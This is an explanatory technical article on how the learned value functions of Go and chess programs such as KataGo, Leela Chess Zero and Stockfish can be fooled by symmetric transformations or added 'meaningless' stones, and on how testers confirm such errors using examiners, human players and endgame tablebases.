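# Adversarial vulnerability of learned value functions in game-playing AI

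## How a game program estimates who is winning

Programs that play Go and chess better than any human use a trained neural network to estimate the game's result from a position, and they choose moves partly by comparing these estimates across the positions they could reach. Researchers call the network, or the part of it that produces the estimate, the value function. It is adversarially vulnerable if someone can change a position in a way that greatly changes the estimate but not the correct answer. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, did this by adding one or two pointless stones to a Go board. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did it by rotating and mirroring chess positions, as part of a study of how to find mistakes in systems whose answers no human can check.

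Most of this research concerns a handful of programs. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. KataGo, which plays Go, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), which plays chess, are open-source programs built on the same method. Stockfish is also an open-source chess program, but its design is rather different.

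### The rules of Go

Two players take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and Black goes first. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board. The ko rule forbids moves that would repeat an earlier position. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

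*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, by KataGo's author (Wu, 2019), explains the scoring in a footnote. Each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end of the game, and the second player gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. The empty intersections a player surrounds are that player's territory.

Human Go players stop when the outcome is clear, agree which stones are dead (their owner could not save them from capture) and remove them before counting. Computer programs commonly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board exactly as it stands. Under these rules, a few dead enemy stones left inside a large territory can cost its owner the surrounding empty points, so a program that passes before capturing them can lose a game that human players would score as a win. One of the attacks on KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman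 Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) exploits this difference.

### The true value and the learned estimate

Neither game involves chance or hidden information, so every position has a true value: the result that follows if both sides play perfectly from there on. The definition runs backwards from the end. A finished game is worth +1, 0 or −1 to the player whose turn it would be, according to whether that player has won, drawn or lost. For any other position s,

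V*(s) = the largest value of −V*(s′), over all positions s′ that one legal move can reach.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for one side is equally bad for the other. For chess positions with very few pieces, programmers have carried out this calculation in full and stored the answers in endgame tablebases. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes tablebases for six and sometimes seven pieces. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 10^172 possible states for Go, which is too many to store in a table.

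A game program can use a value function to estimate who is winning. AlphaZero starts with random parameters and plays games against itself. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)² between each game's result z and the network's output v for positions from that game. If 100 games pass through some position and the player to move wins 70 and loses 30, the output with the smallest total error is the average result, (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4. KataGo's training uses a different error formula, designed for predicting a win or a loss, for the same purpose. Wu notes that an entire game provides only one noisy binary result to learn from. He therefore also trained KataGo's network to predict the final score and the eventual owner of each point, so the training procedure could identify where on the board a prediction went wrong.

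The number is, strictly, a forecast of how games between copies of the program tend to end. Fluri and colleagues describe Leela's number as the expected outcome under optimal play, which is what a user wants, but training produces that estimate only to the extent that the self-play games resemble optimal play.

The bigger problem is positions that those games rarely or never contain. KataGo's main training run of 2019 produced about 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games. Suppose a thousand samples in a set of that size contain some odd formation, and a network trained with AlphaZero's squared error outputs +1 for all of them when the result is −1. Each has the largest possible error, (−1 − 1)² = 4, but together they add less than 0.00002 to the average over the whole set. Correcting them would barely lower the average that training minimises, and correcting errors on a formation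 that never came up would not lower it at all. A network usually generalises correctly to positions outside its training games (otherwise these programs could not play), but a low average error is no evidence about any particular rare position.

Self-play training should remove any weakness that an opponent exploits, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and that self-play will tend to have found the easy exploits already. The guarantee doesn't extend to real training runs, where both players share one network and so tend to share its misjudgements. The same researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in over 97% of games at superhuman settings, even though this opponent loses to human amateurs.

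### Two ways of looking ahead

Programs normally look ahead instead of choosing moves directly from the value function. The two main designs look ahead in different ways, so a faulty estimate has different consequences in each.

AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela use one large network with two kinds of output. Besides the value it produces a policy, a probability for each legal move. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of future positions, one visit at a time:

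1. The program starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each step it prefers moves with a high average value so far, a high policy probability and few earlier visits.
2. When the walk leaves the tree, the program adds the new position and has the network evaluate it.
3. The program averages that value into every position along the path, as seen by the side to move there.

After some number of visits (AlphaZero used 800 per move in training), the program plays the move with the most visits. The average value at the position where the search began is the program's estimate after look-ahead, which can differ substantially from the network's own estimate. In training, the policy learns to match the search's distribution of visits. The policy can therefore also cause failures: if it assigns the best move a probability near zero, a short search may barely examine that move, regardless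 of how the value function would evaluate it.

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side always picks its best option and cuts off any line that provably cannot change the result. It also discards lines that only look unpromising. According to Stockfish's documentation, version 15.1 at depth 50 considers only about 1.5 moves per player's turn on average, so a search to that depth skips nearly all possible lines and can miss short checkmates. Stockfish evaluates the positions at the ends of the lines with a small NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network). According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), the first layer was very large, but its 512 outputs fed two layers of only 32 units each and then a single number. One move changes few of the inputs, so the program updates the first layer instead of recomputing it. This makes it possible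 to evaluate millions of positions in one search, according to *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024).

Chess programs examine positions at very different speeds. In their 2017 match, AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Stockfish 18 exceeds 500 million a second on the best hardware. A thousand visits by Leela therefore represent a different amount of computation from a thousand positions in Stockfish.

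Silver and colleagues argued that the designs also handle the network's errors differently. Suppose 100 positions below a move are all even, but the network scores 99 of them at 0 and one, wrongly, at +1. Averaging the scores gives the move 0.01. Alpha-beta search uses the best available score, so it gives the move the full +1 if the side it is calculating for can steer into the misjudged position. Averaging is therefore better when errors are scattered, but if one feature of the board causes the same error in all 100 positions, the average is as wrong as each individual score.

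Stockfish's network is also trained differently, since it learns to reproduce other evaluations instead of learning from game results alone. When the developers added NNUE in August 2020, they trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth (Stockfish, *Introducing NNUE evaluation*). For Stockfish 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored (release commit dated 5 September 2026, reproduced in NextChessMove, *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*, 2026). A systematic mistake in that Leela network can therefore end up in Stockfish's training data, so checking one engine against the other is not a fully independent test.

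### What the network receives

An AlphaZero-type network receives the current arrangement of pieces along with other information about the game, such as recent positions. This input is a stack of board-sized grids called planes, most of them filled with zeros and ones. AlphaZero's Go input has 17 planes, with two for each of the last eight positions (one for each player's stones) and one for the colour to move. Its chess input has 119 planes, which also cover eight positions and include information such as castling rights and the number of moves without progress. Leela's input is similar, with 112 planes that include the last seven half-moves, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*.

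According to Wu, KataGo's input includes the locations of the last five moves and which of them were passes. It also includes some precomputed Go knowledge, such as which stones have one, two or three liberties.

Move history has little effect on a position's true value, beyond determining which moves ko forbids in Go and when repetition makes a draw in chess. But the network takes this history as input, so it can give different estimates for two boards with identical stones if the recorded moves differ. A tester who adds a stone to the board therefore has to invent a history for it. Wang and colleagues objected to the work of Lan and colleagues because the invented history implied that KataGo had itself just chosen a seemingly poor move. According to cp4space, Stockfish's network receives no information about the rule that 50 moves without progress make a draw, and the engine corrects for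 this afterwards.

A network may evaluate a Go position differently when the board is rotated, even though the rules stay the same. Rotations and reflections don't affect the rules of Go, so DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight versions of each position. AlphaZero dropped this practice because chess and shogi generally lack these symmetries.

### Reading the number

Papers and programs report estimates on different scales, and it is easy to misread a gap by a factor of two. Many Go papers use a win rate w from 0 to 1. AlphaZero's chess network and Leela use a score q from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), with 0 for a draw. The conversion is

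w = (q + 1) / 2.

A gap of 0.5 in q therefore equals a gap of 0.25 in w. Lan and colleagues' Go paper uses w and Fluri and colleagues' chess paper uses q, so an error of 0.5 in the Go paper is as large as an error of 1.0 in the chess paper.

Draws complicate this. In chess w is an expected score that counts a draw as half a win, and it isn't the probability of winning. Let p be the probability of a win, d of a draw and l of a loss. Then p + d + l = 1 and q = p − l, and solving for p gives

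p = (q + 1 − d) / 2.

| Score q | Draw probability d | Win rate w | Win probability p | Loss probability l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same q, but in one each side is equally likely to win and in the other a draw is certain. Leela's network gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately, which distinguishes the two cases.

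Chess programs usually display centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) gives the traditional reading, in which +200 is an advantage of roughly two extra pawns. Stockfish's developers have moved away from this reading, and their documentation defines +1.00 (100 centipawns) as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent and 0.00 as a nearly certain draw. If the other half of the games at +1.00 are all draws, then q is 0.5 and w is 0.75. No fixed factor converts a centipawn gap into a win-rate gap. Because a probability cannot rise above 1, an extra 100 centipawns changes the win rate a great deal near equality but hardly at all when the advantage is already crushing.

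### Adversarial examples, and why Go and chess need their own

The idea of attacking a network with tiny changes comes from image recognition, where researchers found that adjusting a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice could make a classifier output a completely different label. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. The usual method of making one follows the gradient, a calculation of how the output responds to a slight change in each pixel. Wang and colleagues noted in 2023 that even the best image classifiers remained vulnerable. In text, every change is visible, so researchers swap in synonyms. For example, they replace "terrible acting" with "awful acting", and a reader can confirm that the review is as negative as before.

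Little of this carries over to board games. Each point on a Go board is empty, black or white, so the gradient does not lead to a legal position and the attacker has to search among combinations. There are 361 × 360 = 129,960 ways to place one black and one white stone on an empty 19-by-19 board. Every such change is visible, and even a small one can alter the true value of a position, since a single stone can take a large group's last liberty and a single pawn can turn a draw into a win. A person can confirm at a glance that an altered photograph still shows the same thing, but the program under test usually evaluates a Go position better than the person checking it, so whoever claims an error has to show in some other way that the true value did not change.

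## Choosing changes that should not alter the estimate

A tester who does not know the right estimate for a position can still find an error by comparing two positions that should have the same estimate. If a program's estimates for them differ by g, at least one is wrong by g/2 or more, although the tester cannot tell which from the comparison alone. Fluri and colleagues call this a consistency check, and software engineers call the expected relation between the two outputs a metamorphic relation.

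The conclusion depends on the two positions being equivalent. If the estimates differ by g and the correct values could differ by up to t, at least one estimate is wrong by at least (g − t)/2. The rules of the game guarantee that t is zero for some changes, but for others a person or a stronger program has to judge how large t could be.

### Turning the board and swapping the colours

In chess, the most widely applicable change is to exchange the two sides. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested language models on chess positions and gave the full procedure:

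1. Reflect the board from top to bottom, so that the first rank (row) becomes the eighth.
2. Change the colour of every piece and give the move to the other player.
3. Exchange the players' castling rights. Castling moves the king two squares towards a rook and puts the rook on the king's other side, and a player may do it only if neither piece has moved.
4. Reflect the en passant square, which marks where a pawn can capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares.
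5. Leave the move counters as they are.

The player to move then has the same options as before, so the correct value for that player is the same. This is true of any chess position.

Rotating the board, or reflecting it without exchanging the sides, is guaranteed to preserve a position's value only under stricter conditions. Pawns advance in one direction, so a quarter turn would leave them moving sideways. A left-right reflection works with pawns if neither side has castling rights. Without pawns or castling rights, all eight orientations of a chess board are equivalent. Such positions are rare in master games, so Fluri and colleagues generated them at random, giving both sides the same four pieces. A failure on one of these boards is a real error, but weak evidence about the positions players usually reach.

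Random generation can produce positions that break the rules. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated an earlier study of Stockfish and found illegal positions in that study's data, including some with both kings in check. Stockfish either crashed on these positions or returned a score anyway.

In Go, the eight orientations of a position are equivalent, as long as the tester transforms the recorded moves and any point that the ko rule forbids in the same way. Exchanging the colours also requires switching who receives komi. If White receives 7.5 points in the original position, Black has to receive them in the exchanged one.

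An exact symmetry can prove that a program's estimates are inconsistent without showing that the network is the cause. Reflecting the board changes the order in which Stockfish considers moves, which affects the lines it cuts off. Martin and colleagues modified Stockfish to consider corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. On random positions searched to depth 10, this eliminated about 95% of the differences. At depth 20 it eliminated only about 10%, so move order accounts for fewer of the differences that remain after a longer search. To test the value function itself, a tester should compare the network's direct outputs, without search.

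### A chess example: castling

Suppose White has a king on e1 and a rook on a1, and may still castle on that side. Black has a king on d7 and a rook on b2, and it is White's turn. White castles, which puts the king on c1 and the rook on d1. The rook now checks Black's king along the d-file while White's king attacks the rook on b2. Black cannot both answer the check and save the rook. A king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king, so the true value for White is +1.

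Reflecting the board from left to right puts White's king on d1 and rook on h1, and Black's king on e7 and rook on g2. White cannot castle with the king on d1 and has no other way to win the rook, so the position is a draw with a true value of 0. A perfect evaluator would score the two boards 1.0 apart, and a careless tester would record that difference as a severe failure.

Exchanging the sides correctly preserves the win. Black then has a king on e8, a rook on a8 and the right to castle, while White has a king on d2 and a rook on b7. It is Black's turn to move. If the tester forgets to transfer the castling right, this position also becomes a draw.

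Hu and colleagues found that 223 of their 500 rotated positions and 349 of their 500 reflected ones had lost castling rights. They kept a pair only if Stockfish's two estimates differed by at most 80 centipawns and 0.05 in win probability. That filter would have removed the example above, but the rules of chess still don't guarantee that the two positions in an affected pair have equal value, so the comparison depends on the accuracy of Stockfish's estimates.

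Other information that a board diagram doesn't show can also give the original and changed positions different values. Testers usually load positions as a line of text in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), which records the castling rights, the en passant square and the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. Resetting that counter can turn a draw into a win, for example when a player with a king and rook needs ten moves to give checkmate but has only five left before the 50-move limit. FEN doesn't record earlier positions, so a program that loads a position this way cannot tell whether the next move repeats a position for the third time, which makes a draw. Because the network may also use earlier positions, a tester should transform the whole history along with the board, or supply no history for either version.

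### Playing a move

A player sometimes has only one legal move, often because the king is in check. With a single move to a new position s′, the definition of the true value reduces to

V*(s) = −V*(s′).

Leela scores a position from the point of view of the player to move, so its score must change sign after a forced move, for example from +0.3 to −0.3. A program that always reports White's score must give the same number before and after. When the tester exchanges colours, the mover's score must stay the same and White's must change sign. Hu and colleagues describe mixing the two conventions as a common error. It would make consistent scores of +0.3 and −0.3 look like a gap of 0.6. The tester must also be sure that the forced move is the only legal one, since an en passant capture is easy to miss.

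Forced moves are uncommon, so Fluri and colleagues also compared Leela's scores before and after playing the move it recommended. If that move is the best one, the true value changes only in sign, as with a forced move. A small drift in Leela's score is normal here, because the score is a forecast made under uncertainty. Before the move, the forecast covers several moves the player might choose, and afterwards it covers only what can follow the chosen one. Over a whole game, these small changes must add up to the difference between the forecast and the final result. For example, if a player has a score of 0.6 and wins 40 half-moves later, the score from that player's side must rise by 0.4 to reach 1, an average of 0.01 per half-move.

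The expected drift is generally on the order of 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves left. Fluri and colleagues did not count such small differences as failures, and the smallest gap they reported was 0.05. They also used positions from the middle of the game, where N is fairly large. With four half-moves left, the same rise of 0.4 would average 0.1 per half-move.

No legal move can improve the true value for the player who makes it, because the value before the move already assumes the best choice. A large rise in the estimate after a legal move therefore means that at least one of the two estimates is wrong. A large fall might only mean that the move was bad. For Leela, however, Fluri and colleagues defined the estimate of a position as the estimate of its best move, so a large fall after that move is also an error. In a position from one master-level game, Leela recommended a rook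 move that allowed White to checkmate, and Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the move.

Another check replaces a piece with a stronger one, such as a rook with a queen. Martin and colleagues expected the owner's score to stay the same or rise. This is usually right, but not always. A queen attacks more squares than a rook, so the swap can cause stalemate, a draw in which the opponent is not in check but has no legal move.

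Martin and colleagues counted two scores x and y as a failure only if both the absolute difference |x − y| and the relative difference |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) exceeded their limits, because a gap in centipawns matters less in a position that is already won. With typical limits of 25 centipawns and 0.25, scores of 1,000 and 1,100 pass because their relative difference is about 0.05, while scores of 50 and 150 fail because theirs is 0.5.

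### Meaningless stones

Symmetries can only produce another version of the same Go position. Lan and colleagues wanted to change the position itself, so they added stones that should make no difference to the result. No rule guarantees that a stone is harmless. They used an examiner, a stronger program whose estimate stands in for the unknown true value, and called a move a meaningless if

|V(s) − V(F(s, a))| ≤ 0.1.

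Here V is the examiner's win rate after look-ahead, and F(s, a) is the position after adding the stone and a pass, so that the same player is still to move. If the stone belongs to the player to move, that player places it and the opponent passes. Otherwise the player to move passes first and the opponent places the stone. The formula tests whether placing the stone is worth about the same as passing, since the board would be unchanged if the stone's owner had passed too. Moves that noticeably harm their owner therefore fail the test, as do useful ones.

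Lan and colleagues chose the tolerance of 0.1 after trying several values, because it led to examples that people found easier to understand.

They made two kinds of change:

- The one-stone change adds a single stone of either colour and a pass.
- The two-stone change adds one black and one white stone and needs no pass. Each stone must be meaningless on its own, and the examiner's estimate with both on the board must also stay within 0.1 of the original. This last condition is necessary because two stones that are harmless separately can matter together.

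The researchers also placed stones only in settled territory, which they defined as points where KataGo's ownership prediction was below −0.8 or above +0.8. The predictions run from −1 for certainly White to +1 for certainly Black. A stone in its owner's territory normally fills a point that the player already had, and a stone in enemy territory is normally dead. A person can often confirm this by looking at one part of the board, without working out who is winning.

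Lan and colleagues showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateur players, one just below and two above the first master grade. The players quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and they accepted the rest after more thought and discussion. In one of the harder examples, a white stone captured a black one, which helped White too little to change the win rate. The definition depends only on the chance of winning, not on the score, so even a stone that loses several points can count as meaningless if one player is far enough ahead.

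Without the territory restriction, the search had to run the examiner more often in seven of eight comparisons. Lan and colleagues suggest that stones in settled territory are more reliably harmless, so a suspicious estimate there is more likely to be a real error.

### A Go example: one wasted point

Whether an added stone is harmless can depend on the scoring rules. Japanese rules use territory scoring, which counts surrounded empty points and captured stones but not the stones a player has on the board. If no useful moves remain and Black has 70 points to White's 63, Black wins by 0.5 after White receives a komi of 6.5.

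A tester now adds a black stone inside Black's territory, followed by a white pass. The stone fills one of Black's points, so Black has 69 and loses by 0.5. Black's correct win rate drops from 1 to 0. The same stone would not change the score under the rules used in most computer Go research, which also count stones.

The two-stone change avoids this problem. Under territory scoring, a wasted white stone also loses White a point, either by filling White's territory or by giving Black a prisoner. The two losses cancel, so Black again wins by 0.5. The examiner should reject the one-stone version, but only if it uses the same scoring rules as the target. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, an added dead stone can also change the result if the opponent never captures it.

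Added stones can also interfere with ko. Suppose Black has just captured a stone in a ko, so White may not take back immediately. If the tester then adds two stones elsewhere, taking back no longer recreates the earlier board, so White may do it at once. This can change the winner if a large group depends on the ko, even when the two stones look pointless.

If the one-stone change ends with a pass, one more pass ends the game. This rarely matters in the middle of a game, but it can matter near the end.

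Changing the move history is harder to avoid because the added stones normally become the latest moves in the record the network receives. Lan and colleagues found that many of their attacks on move choice worked because the networks depended too much on the last move. In their main example, KataGo's network found the correct move on the altered board if its record of recent moves included an earlier white move nearby. Evaluating the same stones with the moves in a different order helps separate errors caused by the board from those caused by the record, even if that order could not arise in a real game.

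| Change | Guarantee | Main trap |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: exchange colours and mirror the board | Exact for every position | Failing to exchange castling rights or convert the score |
| Chess: rotate or reflect the board | Exact without pawns or castling rights; left-right reflection also allows pawns | Castling rights disappear |
| Chess: play the only legal move | Exact; the mover's score changes sign | Mixing score conventions or missing an en passant capture |
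| Chess: play the recommended move | Approximate; a drift of about 1/N is normal | Counting normal drift as an error |
| Chess: replace a piece with a stronger one | Usually the owner's score should not fall | Stalemate |
| Go: rotate or reflect the board | Exact for all eight orientations | Leaving the ko restriction or move history unturned |
| Go: add one stone and a pass | Examiner's win rate changes by at most 0.1 | Losing a point under territory scoring |
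| Go: add one stone of each colour | Examiner's win rate changes by at most 0.1 for each stone and for both together | Lifting a ko restriction or changing the latest moves |

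## Deciding which estimate is wrong

To find out which of two conflicting estimates is wrong, a tester needs other evidence about the true value, such as a stronger program's estimate, a human judgement or an exact calculation.

### What a contradiction proves

Suppose positions s and s′ have the same true value V*, and a program's estimates for them are v(s) and v(s′). The triangle inequality states that going from one number to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly:

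|v(s) − v(s′)| ≤ |v(s) − V*| + |V* − v(s′)|.

The left side is the gap g between the estimates, and the two terms on the right are their errors. The errors add up to at least g, so at least one of them is g/2 or larger.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela in 2023, by default with 400 visits per position, and found that rotating or mirroring a position could change its estimated winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. At least one estimate was therefore off by 34.5 points or more. Suppose the two estimates were 10% and 79%. If the position is a win (100%), the errors are 90 and 21 points. If it is a draw (50%), they are 40 and 29, and if it is a loss (0%), they are 10 and 79. The tester cannot tell from the gap alone whether the position is a win, a draw or a loss.

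The argument still works if 79% is only a forecast of how games will go, not a claim about perfect play, because equivalent positions should also have the same forecast. The correct forecast can then replace V*. A reasonable objection is that some programs give slightly different answers each time they run. Fluri and colleagues avoided this problem by running Leela with deterministic settings.

Comparing more than two versions of a position may not show which estimate is wrong, because the same network produces all the estimates and several could easily share an error. For example, if seven orientations of a board score about 80% and the eighth scores 11%, the eighth looks like the mistake, but the other seven could all be wrong in the same way.

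For the same reason, a program can pass every check and still be wrong. For example, a program that scored every position as even would give the same score after the board was rotated. Fluri and colleagues accepted this limitation because they wanted every failure they reported to be a real error, even if they missed others.

### A stronger program as examiner

Lan and colleagues used an examiner to decide which estimate was wrong. In what they call a value attack, the added stones must make the target's estimate wrong while leaving the examiner's nearly unchanged. Writing v for the target's win rate and V for the examiner's, they required that the same player be to move in both positions and that

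- |v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15, so the target is about right on the original board;
- |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1, so the stones make little difference to the examiner's estimate;
- |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ m, so the target is wrong on the changed board by at least a margin m.

They used margins of 0.5, 0.7 and, in one extreme test, 0.9. A margin of 0.5 means the target and the examiner favour different players, unless one of them rates the position exactly even.

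Suppose the examiner's win rate is 0.90 on the original board and 0.84 on the changed one, while the target's falls from 0.85 to 0.20. The two differ by 0.64 on the changed board, so the attack succeeds at a margin of 0.5 but fails at 0.7.

The criterion depends heavily on the examiner. With m = 0.5, the target's own two estimates need to differ by only 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.25. If the positions are exactly equivalent, that difference proves only that at least one estimate is off by at least 0.125. The claim that the target is wrong by 0.5 depends on the examiner being right.

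Lan and colleagues used KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits as the examiner. They excluded original positions where look-ahead changed this network's estimate by more than 0.1, since these were hard to judge. Their targets were KataGo and three weaker Go programs, including Leela Zero, which lost more than 99% of its games against KataGo when both used 800 visits. KataGo is a credible check on such a program's estimates, although winning games doesn't prove that KataGo's own estimate is right for every position.

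An examiner can also be misled by the added stones. In Lan and colleagues' main example, KataGo with 50 visits missed the winning move on the changed board because the policy gave that move too little probability. The researchers therefore gave the examiner a hint: they took its best move from the original board, played that move on the changed board and had the examiner evaluate the resulting position s″. The final estimate for the changed board was

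max(V(s′), 1 − V(s″)).

The subtraction is needed because V(s″) is the opponent's win rate. If the examiner gives the changed board 0.35, but the opponent's win rate after the hinted move is 0.10, the estimate becomes 0.90, the larger of 0.35 and 1 − 0.10. Taking the larger number makes sense because a position is worth at least as much as any move available in it. But the hint can only raise the estimate for the player to move, so it cannot correct an examiner that already overestimates that player's chances.

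Lan and colleagues point out that the hint lets the examiner find errors even when it is the same program as the target. Its only advantages are then the hint and its longer look-ahead. If the examiner still misjudges the changed board in the same way as the target, their estimates agree and the criterion detects no failure. This could realistically happen with cyclic groups (connected stones that form a closed ring around other stones), which KataGo misjudged in many of its losses to Wang and colleagues' trained opponent.

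Shared errors can also make the criterion identify the wrong estimate as the mistake. Suppose a position is lost, but the target and examiner both give it 0.9. After the stones are added, the examiner still gives 0.9, while the target correctly gives 0.1. The target's two estimates do contradict each other, but the result counts as a successful attack on the changed board even though the target's mistake was on the original one.

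Using KataGo to grade other players raises similar concerns. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measured how many points each move lost according to KataGo at 1,000 visits, and acknowledged that this may favour programs with a similar design. Measuring in points can also count a move as an error when it does not change the result. On this measure, Go programs appeared to make more than four times as many errors as human professionals, partly because a program that is winning may give up a few points to make the win safe, and partly because programs play on in hopeless positions where a professional would resign.

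### Confirmation by weaker players

A person who would lose badly to KataGo can still recognise some of its mistakes. In Lan and colleagues' study, the three amateurs quickly accepted the added stones as meaningless in 90% of the examples. This supports the claim that the positions were equivalent, and so that the target's win rates for them were inconsistent, but it does not show which win rate was right.

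In the second part of the study, the researchers tested whether the players could recognise a wrong move. They used policy attacks, in which the added stones make the program choose a losing move. They kept only cases where, according to the examiner, the program's original move was good on both boards and its new move was bad on both. They then showed the players both boards and both moves. The players confirmed that the new move turned a win into a loss in 100% of cases when the program was a network without look-ahead, but in only 70% when it used look-ahead.

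Lan and colleagues attribute the difference to look-ahead, which tends to avoid obviously bad moves and so leaves subtler mistakes. In one case, White had to save a group of stones, but KataGo played elsewhere after a search of 100 visits, and the players found it hard to work out what would follow. The unconfirmed 30% may well be mistakes, but the only evidence for that comes from the examiner.

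According to the paper's abstract, the program played an obviously inferior move in 90% of the examples, but the body reports the 90% figure only for the judgements about meaningless stones. The study also had no control boards, such as ones where the added stones mattered, so it is hard to know how readily these players would have agreed with a false claim.

A weaker program can also do the checking that the amateurs did. Lan and colleagues tested this on NoGo, a game on a Go board in which captures are illegal and a player with no legal move loses. The target network had won all 1,000 games against a traditional tree-search program running 1,000 simulations per move, yet that program could confirm the target's wrong moves in 10 of 20 games. The program didn't use the target's network, so its confirmation was more independent than that of an examiner that did.

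### Chess positions with a known result

When a player can force checkmate, anyone can prove the position's true value by playing through every defence. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12 in which White can force checkmate in five moves. The true value after the correct first move is +1 for White, but Leela's network estimated it at 0.27. Leela failed to find the checkmate even after more than a million visits.

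Endgame tablebases also give exact answers. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts them with engines, which can evaluate any position but are not guaranteed to be right. Tablebases still require some care with the repetition and 50-move rules, although the study found that these rules hardly affected its results.

Martin Müller's group at the University of Alberta has used tablebases to count how often chess programs choose a wrong move. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela 0.27 on all non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, including the kings. They used only positions where the choice of move could change the result, and counted a mistake when Leela turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Adding up their results for about 20.7 million positions gives these totals:

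| Network | Mistakes by the policy alone | Mistakes with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, early in training | 2,062,448 (10.0%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong, best available in May 2021 | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With 400 visits, the strong network made no mistakes with three pieces. The remaining mistakes are rare, but each is definitely a mistake. The policy alone did worst on drawn positions with a queen against a rook, where it made mistakes about 2% of the time. Only 3.4% of the positions in that endgame are draws.

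*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela 0.29. The tests included a 1% sample of several five-piece endgames, and the half-move counter was set to zero in every position. Without search, Stockfish chose a wrong move in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, against 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. With a 400-node search, both programs made far fewer mistakes on four of the endgame sets where they had differed most, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish.

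This comparison is weak evidence of which program is better at full strength. The researchers set Stockfish to an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of 2850, whereas Zhou and Riis give 3555 for Stockfish 14. A search of 400 nodes is also very small for Stockfish.

These studies measure wrong moves, which are not the same as wrong estimates. A program can choose the right move despite badly misjudging the position, as long as it misjudges the alternatives even more. Haque and colleagues left a systematic test of Leela's value function to future work, but they did report some individual estimates. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws:

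| Move | True value | Network's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kc3 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Kd3 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Kd5 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Here the tablebase shows exactly how wrong each estimate is, which neither a contradiction nor an examiner can do.

### Solved positions in Nim and Go

Nim is simple enough to have an exact answer for every position. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winner can be found by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above the other. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses; otherwise, that player wins. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, two columns have an odd number of ones, so the first player can win by taking the whole heap of 9, which makes every count even.

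Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and checked whether its value function favoured the correct player. With five heaps, it was right in about 90% of all 3,840 positions. On random samples of 10,000 positions, it was right a little over 60% of the time with six heaps and about 50% with seven, no better than guessing. Yet the seven-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for roughly the first 420 rounds of training, so its progress in games did not show that its estimates had become accurate.

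Nim is unusually hard for a neural network because removing a single counter anywhere can change which player is winning. Zhou and Riis note that in chess and Go, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is winning, whereas in Nim it can give none. The failure therefore shows that self-play can leave a value function close to useless, but not how often this happens in Go.

Go has no equivalent of chess tablebases, because a Go board fills up as the game goes on, whereas captures simplify a chess game. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) lists earlier exact results for a 5-by-5 board and for some openings of a 7-by-7 variant. Such results depend on the solver being free of bugs, so the paper also reports a comparison of its own solver with a brute-force calculation on tiny boards, which found no mismatches in 7,538 positions.

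A solver can find exact answers on larger boards if safe stones separate the unfinished areas, because it can analyse each area separately and combine the results. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used 22 such endgame puzzles from a 1994 book, in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. KataGo 1.12.4 with a strong network found a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% of the time with 100 visits. On 126 easier positions, those figures rose to 94% and 98%. In games against the solver that started from positions like these easier ones, KataGo held the win 90.8% of the time.

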